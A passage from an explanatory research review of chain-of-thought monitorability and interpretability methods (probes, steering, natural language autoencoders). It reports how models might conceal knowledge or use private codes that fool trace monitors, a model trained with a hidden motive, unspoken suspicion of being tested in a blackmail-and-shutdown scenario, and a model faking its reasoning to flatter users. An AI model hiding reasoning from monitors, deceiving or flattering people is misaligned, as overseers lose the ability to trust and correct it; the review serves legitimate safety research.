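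The content of the reasoning also mattered. Replacing it with the same number of dots did not reproduce the benefit, unlike the numbers that helped Astra with mathematics. Giving the agent an accurate table of every lock did not reproduce it either. Similarly, correct facts helped the systems in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* only a little. When the agent received reasoning written for a history with one lock set differently, it acted on that reasoning even though its own history contradicted it.

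An observer could therefore learn a lot from these traces. If the agent writes that beta.log is unlocked, it will probably act as though it is, and a wrong statement shows that it is mistaken about the files. But the traces tell an observer about facts that change, not about what "locked" means. This fits Levy and colleagues' view that a trace stores working state. The experiment covers only small models, so Astra might not need to write anything to keep track of three flipped locks.

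### Whether models leave concepts out deliberately

A model might also omit an explanation to conceal what it knows. To do that reliably, it would need control over its chain of thought, and until Astra, OpenAI's models had very little. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, reports tests of 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired an existing benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lower-case letters, add a given word to every sentence or avoid words closely related to the problem.

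The leading models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They had usually understood the instruction, and they often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking it but continued anyway. Telling them they were being monitored raised compliance only slightly. Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning reduced it, and in one open-weight model the compliance rate fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning.

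Of OpenAI's instructions, the one to avoid certain words is most similar to the case of a concept missing from the reasoning. If a model can't keep the word "idempotent" out of its reasoning when told to, it is unlikely to be leaving out explanations of idempotency as part of a plan. A code agent also has no evident reason to hide such an explanation. Habit and lack of need better explain why these explanations are missing in RACE-Bench. The test is limited because OpenAI asked models to follow odd instructions and did not observe any trying to conceal something for their own purposes.

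This argument is weaker for newer models. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and Astra 60.9%. OpenAI's researchers also found that Astra's control grew during reinforcement learning, the opposite of the March result. An evaluator can no longer assume that Astra is incapable of concealing knowledge, but the ability to omit a word on request is not evidence that a model does so unasked.

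### Rewarding informative traces

If models increasingly don't need to write their reasoning, developers could reward them for writing it in a useful form. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, analyse what a trace must contain for a monitor to detect something about the output, such as code written to cheat a test. They start from the mutual information between the chain of thought *C* and the output *A*:

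```
I(C; A) = H(A) − H(A | C)
```

*H(A)* is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the trace, and *H(A | C)* is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the two are equal, the trace contains no information about the output, and a monitor that reads it can do no better than guess. Anwar and colleagues show that mutual information above zero is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, because the monitor may be unable to extract the information, a problem they call the information gap. For example, if an agent always writes "first approach" before it cheats and "second approach" before it works honestly, its trace fully predicts whether it will cheat, but a monitor without the code can't use the trace to make that prediction.

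Rewarding mutual information alone could therefore encourage a private code as easily as a clear account. Rewarding what a particular monitor can infer from the text avoids that problem, but makes the text depend on what that monitor recognises. Any such reward also puts training pressure on the chain of thought, which OpenAI has committed to avoiding in its leading models.

A more informative trace would not necessarily explain more concepts. A monitor that reads "Create the key before the loop and reuse it" can already predict almost everything about where the key will go. Adding a correct definition of idempotency would barely improve that prediction, so the agent would get almost no extra reward for writing one. A developer who wanted explanations of concepts would have to reward them directly, and the agent might then learn to recite definitions whether or not it used them.

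## Evidence from inside the model

Liu and colleagues concluded from RACE-Bench that code agents understand domain concepts internally, but they measured only the agents' text and code. Anyone who has a model's parameters can search the network's activity for a concept that is missing from its reasoning trace.

### Probes and steering

At each token, every layer of a transformer passes a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation, to the layer above. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a particular piece of information in activations. To build one for idempotency, an experimenter could collect samples of payment code, half with safe retries and half with retries that might bill a customer twice. The model would read each sample, and the experimenter would record an activation *h* at the end. A linear probe then learns a weight for every number in *h*:

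```
p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

h = the activation
w = one learned weight for each number in h
b = a learned constant
p = the probe's estimate of the chance that the retries are safe
```

If the probe also works on new samples that never use the word "idempotent", the activation contains information about whether the retries are safe. The model may not use that information, since activations contain plenty that makes no difference to what the model does next. With enough labelled examples, a flexible probe can also learn to compute an answer that the model never computed, so researchers usually prefer linear probes, which can only compute a weighted sum of the activation's values. Even a linear probe can pick up on a coincidental difference between the samples, such as more comments in those with safe retries.

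To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers change the activation and watch what the model does. In steering, they add a vector *v* while the model runs:

```
h′ = h + α·v
```

α sets the strength and direction of the push. The vector *v* might be the probe's weights, or the difference between the average activations for safe and unsafe code. If subtracting *v* made the payments agent create its key inside the loop, and subtracting a random vector of the same length did not, the agent was probably relying on the information. But a strong push can damage the model's performance in general, or produce activity that never occurs naturally. It is also hard to interpret a push that doesn't change the behaviour, because a probe can sometimes read information from a direction that the model doesn't respond to.

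### Disguised actions in Mystery Blocksworld

In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts that a model's text never named. They studied QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, on Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about rearranging blocks with four actions (pick up, put down, stack and unstack) while holding only one block at a time. Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules but replaces the names with unrelated words. For example, "pick up" becomes "attack", and the action requires "harmony" instead of an empty hand.

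Disguising Blocksworld puzzles with new names doesn't change their logic, but QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 96% to 35%, and its average trace grew from about 3,600 tokens to 16,000. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested 14 more sets of names and found that accuracy fell most when the names had coherent alternative meanings. The model solved only 5% of the puzzles with gardening terms, but it solved 65% with random strings because it recognised Blocksworld and said so in its trace. The researchers left the random strings out of the main analysis. They did not see the model recognise the game under the other names, so any link it made between "attack" and picking up a block did not appear in its traces.

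To look for the link, they averaged the activations at the tokens that named each action, then subtracted the average for all four actions. The resulting vectors represented what distinguished each action from the other three. They compared these vectors across sets of names by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. As the traces went on, the vectors for names with the same meaning, such as "attack" in one set and "illuminate" in another for "pick up", became more similar to each other and to the vectors from ordinary Blocksworld. The similarity levelled off at around 7,000 tokens, roughly when the model stopped examining single actions and began to try sequences of them.

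The steering experiment tested whether this change helped. Kharlapenko and colleagues took the refined vectors from solved puzzles and mixed them into an early stretch of the traces for 100 other puzzles:

```
h′ = (2/3)·h + (1/3)·v,   rescaled to the original length of h
```

Under the original disguise, accuracy rose from 33% to 43%. Vectors averaged over all the sets of names raised it to 44%, which suggests that they captured something about the action and not only the word "attack". But the gain was largest under this disguise. The average gain over the 14 sets of names was about 4 percentage points, and even that is probably too high, because it uses the best of four layers for each set.

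Adding random vectors to the first ten layers also improved accuracy, perhaps by blurring the everyday meanings of the words. From layer 20 upwards, the refined vectors did better than random ones. Subtracting the refined vectors lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting vectors for the wrong actions. These comparisons are good evidence that QwQ-32B used the refined meanings, but it didn't depend on them heavily. Its accuracy stayed reasonable even when the researchers replaced the activations for every action with a single vector, so it could apparently recover what it needed from other parts of the text.

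The refined vectors were not enough to solve the puzzles either. Kharlapenko and colleagues gave QwQ-32B's traces to Qwen2.5-32B, the base model it was developed from, and similar vectors formed in that model too, only slightly more slowly. Yet Qwen2.5-32B solved none of the disguised puzzles when it had to write its own reasoning. A concept can therefore form in a model's activations while it reads a good explanation, even if the model can't do the task. Finding idempotency in a code agent's activations would not show competence without evidence from the agent's behaviour.

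### An explanation that does not match the circuits

QwQ-32B's text left out a meaning that its activations contained. A model can also explain a method that it did not use. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), an Anthropic study led by Jack Lindsey, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps. The researchers built a substitute for parts of the network out of components that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. They traced which components influenced which others, and checked the connections by suppressing components in the original model. They found two paths at work in parallel:

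```
rough size:   about 36 + about 60      → about 92
last digit:   ends in 6 + ends in 9    → ends in 5
combined:                              → 95
```

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, but the circuits they had found did not contain this procedure.

Claude's explanation correctly describes how to add, and anyone who followed it would get 95. It is therefore evidence that Claude explicitly understands addition, but not evidence of how Claude produced the answer. This is probably because Claude learned to explain addition from text by people, who carry the 1, and learned separately to add within a forward pass. The models in the silent-training experiments could not have learned to explain their rules this way, because no text explaining those rules existed.

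The result concerns short sums and an explanation Claude gave afterwards. If a model writes out a long addition digit by digit, the carried digits may well help it reach the answer. The substitute network also only approximates the model, and the researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, an article on the study, mentions a less innocent mismatch, in which Claude sometimes fakes its logic to agree with a user.

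### Hidden knowledge

A circuit study can take a great deal of work for a single prompt. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked a broader question, whether models contain more factual knowledge than they express. Their definition applies the same test to what is inside the model and what comes out. Take a question and a set of plausible answers, and give each answer a score. The model's knowledge of the fact, *K*, is the share of pairs in which a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one:

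```
K = pairs with the correct answer scored higher
    -------------------------------------------
    all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer
```

An external score uses only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, such as the probability that it writes the answer or that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score may use activations, and Gekhman and colleagues used a linear probe for theirs. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if its average *K* is higher with the internal score than with any external one, by a statistically significant margin.

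In one real example, Gemma 2 9B had to name the company that makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Candidate answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
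| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. In the first column of scores, "Volvo" beats every wrong answer except "BMW", while "Volvo Buses" beats none, so *K* is 3/8. When the model judges the answers, "Volvo Buses" beats three wrong answers and "Volvo" beats two, so *K* is 5/8. "Volvo Buses" also ties with "BMW Group", but a tie doesn't count. The probe scores both correct answers above all the wrong ones, so its *K* is 1. The relative gap is 60%, because 1 is 60% higher than 0.625, the best external score in the table.

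Gekhman and colleagues ran the test on three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model made 1,000 attempts at each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe had the higher *K* for every model and type of question, with an average relative gap of 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

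The probe had an advantage, however, because it was trained on labelled answers to other questions of the same four types, while the external scores were not. Some of the gap may therefore come from a way of weighing the evidence that the probe learned but the model may never use. The practical benefit was also modest. Picking the answer with the highest probe score out of the 1,000 attempts raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, while picking the most probable answer gave 22.3%.

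Among the external scores, asking the model to judge an answer always revealed more of its knowledge than measuring how likely it was to write that answer. A model that never mentions a concept may therefore still recognise a correct account of it. But recognising a fact, such as who made a bus, is easier than applying a concept, and the models in the study of potemkin understanding often failed to apply concepts they had defined correctly.

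### Internal and stated beliefs in games

An agent also has to infer facts about its current situation and act on them. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) directly compared what an agent states with what its activations contain. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on three kinds of game. In the first, two players repeatedly choose between actions A and B, and their points depend on both players' choices. The second is a simplified poker with 20 cards. In the third, The Chameleon, all the players but one know a secret word, and they give one-word clues to find out who doesn't.

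The researchers used linear probes to infer hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, from a model's activations just before it acted. They also gave the model the same context and asked it to state those facts. The probes were more accurate in four of five comparisons: an opponent's strategy, the equilibrium strategies of a game, an opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. The models' stated answers were more accurate only for the secret word.

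Sobotka and colleagues attribute the exception to their method. They could not train an ordinary probe for the secret word, so they compared the activations with the model's own vectors for the candidate words. The internal reading therefore did better than the model's stated beliefs in every case where a probe had been trained on labelled games, and worse in the one case where it had not. For the repeated games, the probe trained on about 2,600 games, whereas the model stated its beliefs without any practice. With the same number of corrected examples, the model might have stated them better too. The comparison is strong evidence that the information was present in the activations, but weaker evidence that the models had formed accurate beliefs they couldn't report.

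The information was also harder to recover when it took more inference to work out. Probes of a larger model were more than 75% accurate at identifying which of two types of opponent it faced when this took one step of inference, but less than 65% accurate when it took two.

The researchers then steered the models towards particular beliefs, such as that an opponent held a high card, and compared their actions with a target, the actions they chose when the belief was true. In the repeated games, steering brought the actions closer to the target in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. For gpt-oss 20B in poker, the figure was close to chance. The models also often failed to choose the best reply to the strategy the probe found. When the best reply was action A, they often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when it was B, they gave it a much lower probability, apparently because A came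 first in the prompt.

When Sobotka and colleagues wrote the probe's finding into the prompt, it influenced the models' actions much more than it had as an activation and partly corrected the preference for A, but it did not consistently earn the models more points. Similarly, a code agent could contain the information that a retry is unsafe and still write the retry. Stating that information in the trace might make the agent more likely to act on it.

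### Translating activations into text

A probe finds only what its maker thought to look for. A natural language autoencoder has no such fixed target, since it translates an activation into ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two further copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for a close match:

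```
activation h  →  description in English  →  reconstructed activation ĥ

reward = −(average squared difference between h and ĥ)
```

The reward does not require the description to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbaliser on activations paired with Claude's summaries of the preceding text, so that it would start out writing ordinary English. They report that the descriptions nevertheless became more informative during training, for example about a user's occupation when the context implied it.

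Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that as Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet, the tool's descriptions mentioned "rabbit" as the planned rhyme before Claude wrote it. The researchers also tested the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a hidden motive. An automated auditor using the descriptions identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts, even without access to the training data behind it, compared with less than 3% using other tools.

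### Unspoken awareness of being tested

These translations can suggest that a model suspects it is being tested, even when its reasoning doesn't mention a test. Claude sometimes writes this suspicion in its reasoning, but not always. In one simulation, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds material it could use to blackmail the engineer. In some runs, Claude declined to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but a translation read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

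Anthropic measured how often translations showed such awareness in other settings:

| Setting | Translations showed awareness of a test |
|---|---|
| Test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of coding problems | 26% of problems |
| Real conversations on claude.ai | less than 1% |

In the destructive-action test, Claude never wrote that it was in a test. The SWE-bench figure is especially relevant to code agents because on SWE-bench, as in code agents' work, models work on real projects and write little about anything except the task.

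However, the suspicion of being tested could have come from the verbaliser, which is a copy of Claude. If an activation reveals that the text is a contrived story about blackmail, the copy may infer that the scenario is a test whether or not the original did. The real conversations are also an imperfect control, because they differ from benchmark problems in many ways besides being real. Ordinary coding sessions would be a closer comparison.

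As further checks, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited prompts to make them more realistic, and steered the model towards and away from awareness of a test. Both moved the measure in the expected direction, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a critique of the method. The critique accepts that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. This is more cautious than concluding that Claude believed it was in a test, because a state that responds to artificial-looking prompts would pass the same checks.

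A model's suspicion that it is being tested can affect its behaviour. In earlier work that the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* singles out as influential, Anthropic suppressed internal representations linked to being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and misaligned behaviour became more common in some tests. A trace that omits the suspicion can therefore omit part of the reason the model behaved well.

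### Whether a translation describes the activation

A description can be enough to reconstruct an activation without explaining what the activation contains. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which a similar tool's descriptions were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the tool did. Chalnev concluded that the high score mostly confirmed that the cycle of describing and reconstructing activations was working, not that the descriptions were good.

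Some translations are plainly false. In one of Anthropic's examples, a translation attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that didn't contain it. A reader can catch such an error by checking the text, but can't check a claim about the model's reasoning this way. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across translations and try to confirm them by other methods.

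Another objection, known as text inversion, is that a verbaliser may work out what text the model was reading and write about that. Suppose a translation of the payments agent's activity mentions double billing. The agent may have been thinking about double billing, or the verbaliser may have recognised a retry loop and added the obvious concern. In the second case the translation, like Watson's reconstructions, shows only that a copy of the model knows about double billing.

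One partial test uses models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), verbalisers trained only on the original models named the secret word at 14–27% of token positions in 12 such fine-tuned models. The verbalisers could not have copied the word from the text, but they might have guessed it from the hints.

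Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, came closer to ruling this out by subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and translating the difference. Subtraction should remove much of what the two models share, including what both take from the text, and leave what the fine-tuning added. For most of the models, the translation still revealed the secret word. Further reinforcement learning on such differences improved the results on models not used in that training. This is better evidence that translations can reveal something specific to the model, although a secret word planted by fine-tuning is a simpler target than an agent's grasp of a concept.

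An experimenter also needs to know whether simply asking the model would have revealed the same information. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes this comparison. One of its tests uses English essays by writers with nine native languages. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B for the writer's native language in 32 phrasings, sometimes giving it the essay and sometimes only translations of its own activations on the essay. If the model answers correctly from the translations but not from the essay, its activations contained knowledge that it did not state when asked directly.

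Translation also takes a lot of compute, because the verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for each activation. The Jacobian lens needs less, because it reads out concepts with one fixed calculation per layer. It is based on Jacobians, which measure how small changes in a layer's activity would affect later activity. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning, such as "Bizet" in a question about the composer of *Carmen*. They present these results as preliminary.

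*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported on 3 December that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team has accordingly moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Lindsey writes that as models do more reasoning without writing it down, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. When Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders in May, it considered them too computationally demanding to run on every token of a long transcript or to monitor a model on a large scale during training.
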